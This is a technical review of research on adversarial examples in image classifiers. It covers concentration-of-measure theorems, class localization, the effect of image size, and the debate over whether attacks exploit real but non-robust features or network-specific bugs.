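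Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treated images as points in a cube, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. They assumed that a class's density is nowhere more than U times the uniform density, and that the classifier assigns that class to at most half of the cube. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian vector gives a uniform point in the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. This turns the Gaussian inequality into one for the cube. A random input from the class is then either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

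1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected. If the class fills the cube evenly, then U = 1, and the probability is 99.3% for a budget of 1. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph, two random points in the cube are about 23 apart.

Under L-infinity attacks, however, a classifier that splits the cube at x₁ = ½ withstands perturbations of up to 8/255 on 94% of uniformly distributed inputs, regardless of the number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weak for this norm and show that it can't be much stronger.

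| Theorem | Inputs | Definition of an adversarial example | Applies to a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on two concentric spheres | Error region | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Error region | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of Gaussian noise | Prediction change | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Density of each class at most U in the cube | Corrupted instance | Yes |

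### How concentrated are real images?

The error-region theorems explain the fragility of real classifiers only if real images are concentrated enough. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST with an artificial error set, a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most, placed so that it contained 1% of the images. The average distance from an image to this set was 6.59. They also trained a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, and the average distance from an image to its nearest error was only 1.3. An error rate of about 1% therefore doesn't force errors to be as close as the network's were.

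The sphere theorem doesn't apply to the digits because, unlike a sphere, they vary more in some directions than in others. For Gaussian data, a set with a probability of 1% can be 2.33 standard deviations from the center along the direction of greatest variance. If that standard deviation is large, the errors can be far away in any number of dimensions. Errors can also be very close. Gilmer and colleagues constructed another half-space, along a direction with little variance, that contained only 0.01% of the images but was 0.084 away on average. This fits the boundary-tilting account.

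Later studies searched for the best possible error set instead of constructing a single one. Intrinsic robustness is the highest robust accuracy that any classifier with at least a given error rate could have. Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated it for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). In most settings, this limit was far above the robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks of the time. Jack Prescott, Xiao Zhang and David Evans improved the estimates in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) by searching among half-spaces. Apart from sampling error, such a search can only underestimate intrinsic robustness, because it may miss an error set with an even smaller expansion. The true gap between the limit and the trained networks could therefore be larger than the measured one.

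A sudden drop in robustness as the perturbation budget grows is only limited evidence for concentration, because it appears whenever most images are at similar distances from the decision boundary, whatever the reason. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment that found such a drop on MNIST, a dataset that might not satisfy the assumptions of the theorem being tested.

One version of the argument needs no assumption about how images are distributed. Suppose we make many copies of one image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The copies follow a Gaussian distribution, so the isoperimetric inequality applies to them. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that if a classifier gets a share μ of the copies wrong, at least half of the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

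With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, that distance is 0.23, although the noise has a length of about 5.5 in a CIFAR-10 photograph. For half of the noisy copies to be at least 1 away from every error, the classifier could misclassify no more than about 1 copy in 10²³. A classifier's error rate on noisy images therefore limits how far those images can typically be from an error. The guarantee doesn't cover the clean original, which could be farther from an error.

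### Classes that occupy almost no volume

The guarantee for the cube depends on U, the maximum density of a class. If almost all of a class lies in a tiny part of the cube, its density there must be enormous, and the guarantee becomes weak. Ambar Pal, Jeremias Sulam and René Vidal proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) that robustness requires something like this. If some classifier is robust at an L2 budget of ε, at least one class must be localized, meaning that almost all of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. (They call such classes "concentrated", but this is a different property from concentration of measure.)

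Suppose all inputs lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and the classifier is correct throughout some region and everywhere within ε of it. If the region and this border both fit inside the ball, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about volumes, implies that the region fills at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the ball. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, the region can fill only about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the ball's volume.

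Localization is therefore necessary for even slight robustness in high dimensions, but not sufficient, because the regions of two classes could still be right next to each other. Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition also requires the classes to be separated.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization in three collections of color images: 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 dishes, and the output of 10 image generators, where the task was to name the generator. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, with its sides along the principal components of the data, and calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n, so the class fits in a volume of e^(−λn). Between 32×32 and 96×96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for the seeds, from 0.82 to 2.27 for the dishes, and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the generated images.

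A color image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so with λ = 0.80 a class occupies a volume of e^(−2,458), or about 10^(−1,067), and its maximum density U is at least e^2,458. The guarantee for the cube stays below zero until πε² + ln(2πε) exceeds 2,458, which requires an L2 budget of about 28. That is more than the typical distance of 23 between two random points in the cube. It is also enough to turn any image uniform gray, since this changes each coordinate by at most 0.5, for an L2 distance of at most 0.5 × √3,072 = 27.7. By comparison, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 1.7.

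The measured volumes are rough. Some classes had only 300 original images, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues added rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies to reach at least 30,000 per class. A 96×96 image has 27,648 coordinates, nearly as many as there are images, so the fitted box is probably too thin in many directions. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. If λ at 32×32 pixels were only 0.08, a tenth of the estimate, the guarantee would still be empty up to a budget of about 9.

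Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that localization violates the assumptions behind inevitability theorems based on concentration. This is right for the cube theorem, but the error-region theorems don't limit the density of a class. A class distributed uniformly in a smaller cube with sides of 0.45 also has a λ of 0.80, because e^(−0.80) is about 0.45, but it is still highly concentrated. If a classifier gets 1% of this class wrong, 99% of the class's inputs are within an L2 distance of 0.84 of an error, even though the inputs are typically about 10 apart. For the error-region theorems, the measured concentration of MNIST and CIFAR-10 is a better test than the volume that each class occupies.

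### Do larger images make attacks easier?

Shafahi and colleagues studied the effect of image size by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b×b block of copies. They proved that this multiplies the best achievable L2 robustness by exactly b. Their proof converts a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other. A classifier for large digits can handle small ones if we enlarge them first, which makes any perturbation b times as long. A classifier for small digits can handle large ones if we average each block first, which makes any perturbation shorter by at least a factor of b. The L2 length of the images also grows by a factor of b, so enlarging the digits makes robust classification no harder relative to that length, in line with the pixel-repetition argument.

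With ordinary training, networks still became much more fragile as the digit images grew. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool a network doubled when the images went from 28 to 56 pixels a side, and doubled again at 112. The extra fragility of the ordinarily trained networks therefore came from their training rather than the data.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56×56-pixel images of digits, which have 3,136 coordinates, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs, which spreads each class out and lowers U. The number of coordinates can't explain the difference, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as how much their classes resemble each other.

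Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with high-resolution images from their three collections and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, rather than enlarging small images. For each collection and size, they trained four architectures in four ways, giving 192 networks in total. The four ways were ordinary training, adversarial training, training on JPEG-compressed images, and training on images processed by a denoising network. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation that made it misclassify each image it had classified correctly. They recorded the mean squared change per coordinate that was enough to make the network misclassify 90% of these images.

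The table shows this figure for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes. It also gives the total L2 length, which is the square root of the product of the mean squared change and the number of coordinates.

| Images | Mean squared change, 64 pixels (millionths) | Mean squared change, 400 pixels (millionths) | Reduction | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
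| Vegetable seeds | 667 | 43.2 | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Dishes | 315 | 56.6 | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 71.1 | 3.28 | 22-fold | 0.93 | 1.25 |

At the larger size, the attacker has to move an image farther in total, but can spread the change over 39 times as many coordinates (480,000 instead of 12,288), so each one changes less. For the vegetable seeds, the typical change per coordinate fell from 6.6 to 1.7 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

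The results in the table lie between two simple cases. If larger images only repeated pixels, the L2 length required for an attack would grow by √39, or about 6.2, and the mean squared change would stay the same. If each class filled the cube evenly, the L2 length guaranteed to be enough for an attack would stay constant, and the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. Larger images made attacks easier relative to the size of the image, but the boundary didn't move closer in absolute L2 distance.

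This comparison is most reliable for the dishes, because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every size. Its L2 length rose from 2.0 to 2.7, 4.1 and 5.2. For the other two collections, the most robust network changed with the size, and the L2 length didn't rise at every step.

Some networks became more fragile than either simple case would suggest. On the image-generator task, the mean squared change needed to fool the adversarially trained MobileNet fell about 340-fold, and the L2 length fell from 0.93 to 0.32. The data can't have made this drop unavoidable, because another network withstood a mean squared change 16 times as large on the same images at 400 pixels. The size of the network's own input isn't the whole explanation either. Classifiers built on CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, resized every image to 224×224 pixels, yet the change needed to fool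 one of them on the dishes still fell 6.5-fold with ordinary training.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer. Averaged over the target classes, these needed about two to four times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack. The theory predicts that targeted attacks need a limited amount of extra change if inputs are spread evenly over the cube. In any dimension, reaching a region that fills a thousandth of the cube then takes at most about 1.5 more in L2 length than reaching one that fills half of it.

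### Perturbations that leave the data

Localization makes robust classifiers possible in principle, yet the networks became easier to fool as their classes became more localized. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers an explanation that fits both observations. If images lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, a classifier can be right everywhere on the surface and wrong just off it. As in Bortolussi and Sanguinetti's account, an attacker can exploit the extra dimensions to move an image off the surface.

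Fawzi and colleagues measured how much attackers gain from being able to leave the data distribution. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 that takes 100 random numbers as input, then attacked classifiers on the images it produced. Some attacks could change an image in any way, while others could only turn it into another image the model could generate. The table shows the size of the perturbation needed to change the prediction for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the average image's length.

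| | Any change allowed | Only generated images allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Network with ordinary training | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Network with adversarial training | 0.20% | 0.83% |
| Upper limit from the theorem | 10% | 10% |

Allowing perturbations to leave the data distribution made them about 30 times shorter for the ordinary network, but only about four times shorter for the adversarially trained one. Even the perturbations that stayed within the distribution were at least 12 times shorter than the theorem's limit. That limit may be loose, because the theorem uses a cautious estimate of how quickly the generated image changes with z. These 2018 results therefore don't show how much robustness could still improve.

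Fawzi and colleagues also proved that a classifier can remove most of the advantage an attacker gains by leaving the data if it first replaces each input with the nearest image that the model can generate. If an attacker moves a generated image by a distance r, the replacement is at most r from the attacked image, because the original is that close. The replacement is therefore at most 2r from the original. This means that an attacker who can make any change must move the image at least half as far as one who has to stay within the data. For the ordinary network in the table, this would raise the distance an unrestricted attacker needs from 0.02% to about 0.3%. The guarantee covers only images that the model can generate, so its value for real photographs depends on how accurate the model is.

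### Inevitability and regulation

Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the theorems and practical computation, but argue that current theory gives "a plausible high-level explanation" for the vulnerability of AI classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the sphere theorem probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The measurements support this second view, because networks fail at distances far smaller than concentration requires.

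The survey also covers inevitability theorems that don't depend on concentration. In one, Alexander Bastounis, Anders Hansen and Verner Vlačić fix the number and sizes of a neural network's layers, then construct data with well-separated classes on which every accurate network of that size is fragile. A larger network can avoid this fragility and still be accurate on the same data.

Bastounis and colleagues think regulators should take such results into account. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against people who try to exploit their vulnerabilities, but it sets no numerical standard for resilience. Bastounis and colleagues are right to object to this even if the theorems don't apply to real images, because nobody can test a claim of robustness without a norm for measuring perturbations and a limit on their size.

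## Are adversarial examples made of real but non-robust features?

Networks misclassify images at distances far smaller than concentration of measure requires, so something else must explain why the errors are so close. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the cause is in the data, because ordinary images contain faint patterns that predict the class well but that people don't notice. Nothing in training for accuracy alone stops a classifier from using these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change. The weak coordinates in Tsipras and colleagues' task behave this way, and so does the extra coordinate that reveals the class in Bubeck and colleagues' hidden-subspace task. Researchers built those patterns into the tasks, but Ilyas and colleagues set out to show that photographs contain such patterns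 too.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y of +1 and −1, they use three definitions:

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the average of y·f(x + δ) is still at least γ when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each input.
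- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but isn't γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

For linear features, the dual norm appears again. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh considers f(x) = a·x/s, where s is the root-mean-square size of a·x. An attacker with a budget of ε can lower y·f(x) by ε‖a‖*/s on every input, so

robust usefulness = average of y·f(x) − ε‖a‖*/s

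The earlier Gaussian example has one strong coordinate with mean 2y and 10,000 weak ones, each with mean 0.03y. The noise level is 1 in every coordinate. The sum of the weak coordinates is a better predictor than the strong coordinate, with a usefulness of 0.95 compared with 0.89. Under an L-infinity attack of 0.06, the strong coordinate's robust usefulness is 0.87, while the weak sum's is −0.95 because the attack completely reverses its correlation with the class.

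Classifiers in this framework output the sign of a weighted sum of features. Ordinary training gives weight to useful features, whether or not they are robust.

### Filtering the training images

The first experiment tests whether ordinary training can produce a robust classifier if only the training images change. Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, and treated the outputs of its last hidden layer as its features. For each training image, they chose another at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps, until its features matched those of the first image. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Since the starting image was random, anything in it that doesn't affect the network's features should have no systematic link to that label.

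They then trained a new network on these filtered images in the ordinary way. As a control, they made another set of images by the same method, but used an ordinarily trained network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the original test images.

| Training | No attack | L2 attack of 0.25 | L2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
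| Ordinary, filtered through the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, filtered through the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The two filtered sets give similar accuracy without an attack, but only the first gives any real robustness. Other architectures trained on the filtered images give the same results, so the images don't merely encode one network's weights. Ordinary training therefore doesn't always produce a fragile network, and how robust the network is depends heavily on the training images.

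Filtering still gives much less robustness than adversarial training. Part of the gap comes from a mismatch between filtered and real images. Under an attack of size 0.25, accuracy was 77% on the filtered training images, 62% on filtered test images and 48% on real test images.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later used AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy under attack was 18.9% at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, but only 12.4% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

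Li and colleagues conclude that robust features alone aren't enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues instead think the filter failed. At 8/255, most successful attacks on a network trained on filtered images also changed the outputs of separately trained copies, which suggests that all the copies had learned the same non-robust features from the filtered images. This seems plausible given the linear examples, because a robust feature can be a combination of many small patterns, and a new network can rely on just a few of them.

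### Training on images with the wrong labels

In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary network to perturb each CIFAR-10 training image, within an L2 budget of 0.5, until the network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then labelled the image with that class. The changes were too small for a person to notice, so every image looked mislabelled. For example, a picture of a cat might be labelled "deer". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

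On CIFAR-10, the new network was right on 63.3% of test images when the target classes were chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing. When the target was always the next class on the list (deer for every cat), it was right on 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. CIFAR-10 is the clearer test because 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in that version are dogs, so always answering "dog" would be right about 58% of the time unless the test set was rebalanced.

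The Gaussian example shows how a learner can get a correct rule from wrong labels. Suppose we shift all 10,001 coordinates of every input by 0.06 toward the other class and swap the label. Relative to the new labels, the strong coordinate has a mean of −1.94, but each weak coordinate has a mean of +0.03, the same as in clean data. A learner that uses these means as weights gives the strong coordinate the wrong sign but still classifies 92% of clean inputs correctly.

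The version with fixed targets is more convincing because anything robust in a cat picture still indicates "cat", so a network that learned to link it with the label "deer" would misclassify clean pictures of cats. The new network predicted the shifted label for only 16.2% of test images. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure but attacked an adversarially trained network. The resulting classifier predicted the true label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%, as one would expect if the perturbations against that network contained little that was useful.

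If the ordinary attack had exploited only quirks unrelated to the classes of real images, the new network would have learned those quirks and failed the test.

### A mismatch between two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues also developed a theory for two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and covariance Σ. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood and classifies x by the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. This classifier depends on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a step in standard deviations of the data along its direction, while the attacker is limited by L2 distance. If the noise in some direction has a standard deviation of 0.01, a step of 0.05 is short in L2 distance but five standard deviations long in Mahalanobis distance. In this theory, a non-robust feature is a direction in which a small L2 step is a large Mahalanobis step.

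Suppose the attacker pays a price C for the size of the perturbation. Up to a constant factor, the attack raises the learner's loss by

sum over i of (1 + 1/(Cσᵢ − 1))² − d

where σᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction and every Cσᵢ exceeds 1. For a given total variance, this is smallest when all the variances are equal, so that the data's measure of distance is proportional to the attacker's. With two directions and C = 4, variances of 1 and 1 give 1.56, while variances of 1.5 and 0.5 give 3.44. The loss here measures how well the fitted Gaussian describes the attacked inputs, not how often the classifier errs, so the theorem supports the geometric picture without directly explaining misclassification.

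Robust training leaves the estimated means alone and changes the covariance. For small budgets, and with a slight relaxation of the attack that becomes exact in high dimensions, each variance σ becomes

σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. This inflates small variances by the largest factor. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where the most accurate weights were (2, 300), the boundary tilts 89 degrees away from the one halfway between the means. With λ = 10, the variances rise from 1 and 0.0001 to 1.19 and 0.103, the weights become (1.68, 0.29) and the tilt falls to 9 degrees. Kumano's rule, which adds the same constant to every variance, has a similar effect.

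Ilyas and colleagues read Tanay and Griffin as attributing the tilt to overfitting. In the Gaussian theory, however, the tilted boundary is the most accurate one, so more data would not straighten it. Ilyas and colleagues also proved that, for the least favorable means, the robust rule's weight vector is more closely aligned with the line joining the class means. That may explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people.

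### Attacks that carry no useful feature

A standard gradient attack on a network can exploit both useful features and the network's own quirks. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes an attack that uses only the quirks. It searches for a perturbation that makes one ResNet-18 predict the target class while ten others, trained from different random initializations, still predict the correct class. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of attempts. Against a newly trained network that was not used in the attack, it succeeded on 0.8%, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack.

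Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The table compares the results with the original ones on CIFAR-10. "Shifted labels" is how often the new network predicted the class after the true one, matching its training labels.

| Attack used to make the training images | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues: standard, L2 budget 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
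| Nakkiran: standard, L2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran: quirks only, L2 budget 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran: standard, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran: quirks only, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned nothing about real images from the quirks. Linear classifiers have the same two kinds of weakness. If the learner in the first Gaussian example, which had 10,000 weak coordinates and no strong one, averages 1,000 samples instead of 10,000, its rule is 98% accurate. But the errors in its weights have an L2 length of 3.2, slightly more than the true means' length of 3. An attacker who moves each input by 5.7 along the errors, perpendicular to the true means, flips nearly every answer without changing the true score. This is a consistent attack in Vilucchio and colleagues' sense. It barely affects a second learner trained on fresh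 samples, because that learner's errors are in a different direction. If we swap the labels of the attacked inputs and train a new rule on them, it classifies only 8% of clean inputs correctly.

Nakkiran also built a task in which fragility comes from overfitting alone. Every image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 were then enough to alter its prediction on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

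In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept all this. They say they meant only that many adversarial examples exploit useful features, not that all do, so fixing a model's bugs won't be enough. They also point out that the attack from which networks learned nothing was the one that didn't transfer, as their account predicts. Their claim that networks trained on the relabelled images rely more on the non-robust features than on the robust ones is less well supported. It holds for both standard L2 attacks in the table, but under the L-infinity attack the networks rely more on the robust features.

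Nakkiran points out that the experiment implies a practical attack. Because the class names are interchangeable, an attacker could leave every training label correct, perturb the images imperceptibly, and make the resulting network confuse the classes in a chosen pattern. Based on the original figures, about 44% of the network's answers would follow that pattern.

### Leaks and copies

The same discussion, which the journal *Distill* published in August 2019, included other comments on whether the new network might have learned in some other way.

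Robust features are one possibility. If the target class is random, the image's original content has no link to the new label, but a targeted attack also nudges the robust features slightly toward the target. In the Gaussian example, this would give the strong coordinate a mean of 0.06 relative to the new label instead of zero. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the relabelled CIFAR-10 images. With random targets, the classifier was right on 23.5% of real test images, so a good part of the 63.3% could have come from this leak. Nonlinear robust features might account for more. With fixed targets, it was right on only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the objection doesn't apply to the 43.7% result.

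*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with random targets on five kinds of medical image. Balanced accuracy was 59% on tissue slides and 82% on chest X-rays, compared with 11% and 50% for guessing. The paper doesn't report a version with fixed targets, so some of this accuracy may also come from leakage. Its comparison with adversarial training doesn't have that problem. On the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded slides from 24.9% to 45.8%.

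A second possibility is that the new network copies the old one. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes, used it to label the training set, and kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels, and without any perturbations, classified 49.7% of test images correctly. Another network, trained on photographs of clothes that a digit classifier had labelled as digits, recognized 91% of handwritten digits. Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs.

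Engstrom and colleagues reply that distilling features is what they have in mind. A half-trained network might link green backgrounds with frogs and mislabel a horse on grass as a frog, and a new network could learn the link from that mistake. As I see it, even if the new network is copying the old one, what it copies has to predict the classes of real images. Otherwise the new network would fail on them, as it did with Nakkiran's attack.

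Goh found a flaw in the definition. Suppose one coordinate, x₁, equals y and another, x₂, is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature x₁ + 100x₂, once rescaled, has a usefulness of 0.71, but an L2 attack slightly larger than 0.01 destroys it. It counts as useful and non-robust even though its fragile part is unrelated to the class. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous for a similar reason, because such a feature can be found in every dataset. The fixed-target experiment can distinguish this kind of feature from one whose fragile part does predict the class. An attack on x₁ + 100x₂ would mainly alter the noise, so a new classifier would learn x₁ backwards and fail on clean inputs.

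The experiment shows that standard attacks on ordinary networks move images along patterns that, by themselves, predict the true classes of new images. This result goes beyond what the definitions can express, but it doesn't show how many attacks depend on those patterns.

### How common are the two kinds of attack?

Crawford and colleagues reproduced the earlier results, getting 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. When they built the attacks with Nakkiran's method, these figures fell to 11.3% and 7.8%.

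To classify an attack, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts. They measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output, as a fraction of the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the copies also treat the altered image as a different class, while a value near 0 means the attack exploits a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. For CIFAR-10 networks, the table shows the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.1.

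| L-infinity budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimization | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

For an ordinary network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget are bugs, but at 8/255 hardly any are. Bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran's method found them on nearly every image. But a standard attack keeps lowering the loss until it runs out of steps, and with a larger budget it also alters shared features.

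The column for sharpness-aware minimization is good evidence that bugs and fragile features are separate weaknesses. This training method looks for weights at which the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It removed many of the bugs and raised accuracy under an attack of 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average L2 perturbation needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

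Random flips, crops and color changes also distinguish standard attacks from attacks designed not to transfer. After such changes, standard attacks at 16/255 still produced the target class 95% of the time. With the attacks designed not to transfer, the network returned to the correct class in 86% of cases.

### Do the features belong to the data or to the models?

Four copies of one architecture, trained the same way on the same images, could share a blind spot that has nothing to do with the data, and Crawford and colleagues' measure would count it as a feature. The relabelling experiment handles this better because it requires success on real images. It doesn't settle whether every learner would pick up the same features, and Engstrom and colleagues allow that only certain architectures might be able to learn them.

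Li and colleagues filtered images through an ordinary network, as in Ilyas and colleagues' control, and trained new networks on these non-robust images without labels. They used three self-supervised methods: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of an image; masked image modeling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all the training methods was 0.307 for the non-robust images and 0.791 for images filtered through a robust network. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, contrastive learning scored 0.074 on the non-robust images, compared with 0.645 for ordinary supervised training.

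Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training, not real features. The measurements are convincing, but the conclusion depends on a stricter meaning of "real". Training without labels does little to make a model represent a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. People might reasonably object to a classifier that depends on such a pattern, but the pattern still predicts the class.

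Other papers attribute adversarial examples to the model rather than the data. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) consider d random Gaussian points in d dimensions, each with its own label. With d = 10,000, the points are about 141 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point withstands any L2 perturbation up to about 70. A linear network trained to output 1 for the correct label and 0 for all others can fail after a perturbation whose size doesn't grow with d. To output exactly 0 for the other points, it has to use only the small part of each point that is perpendicular to all the rest. That part belongs to the robust pattern rather than being a misleading feature of the data, and the network ignores the rest of the pattern. However, because the task is to memorize random points, the result is weak evidence about features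 that predict the classes of new images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also attributes fragility to the model, specifically to interference between features that share dimensions.

Non-robust patterns can also cause mistakes when nobody is attacking. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet images. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of them, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 4.3%. They argue that fine detail misleads the ordinary network on the second group, because removing it corrected 31.8% of those answers. But that group contains only images the ordinary network got wrong, so any alteration can only raise its accuracy there. Cropping 2% from the edges took about a third of the images out of the group, but a similar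 number of new ones replaced them, which is consistent with many being borderline cases.

Their transplant test is more informative. When Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of a misclassified image onto an image that both networks got right, it caused the same wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. The host images were presumably easy to classify, which makes this a demanding test. Even so, the effect of the misleading detail seems to depend on the image around it, whereas a feature of a linear classifier would add the same amount to the score of any image.

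### Why attacks transfer between models

If several networks learn the same non-robust features, an attack that reverses those features in one should fool the others. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images, as measured on real test images, were also fooled more often by ordinary attacks on the ResNet-50. Nakkiran's attack fits the same trend, since networks trained on its images don't learn to classify real ones, and the attack doesn't transfer to other networks.

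Whether attacks transfer between models seems to depend more on the training method than on the architecture. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks, even when both were ResNets. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that a shared architecture mattered most for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered most for another.

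Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, but it does not necessarily make attacks transfer less. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers and more strongly between adversarially trained ones, even with different architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) proposes that attacks on adversarially trained networks transfer because they have to disturb the parts of an image that carry its meaning, which nearly every good classifier relies on. Transfer is therefore evidence that two models share features, but not that the features are non-robust.

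## Do the results for linear classifiers carry over to deep networks?

Much of the algebra carries over because a network's score changes almost linearly over a small enough step, with the score's gradient in place of the weights w. Whether such a step reaches the decision boundary depends on the network. Several theorems prove that it does for networks with random weights. For trained networks, the proofs cover only simple cases, and experiments show that training can make a network both more linear and more robust.

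### Why a network is nearly linear up close

Many image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies and adds, so its score is exactly linear. Take a network with two hidden units:

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂) − max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

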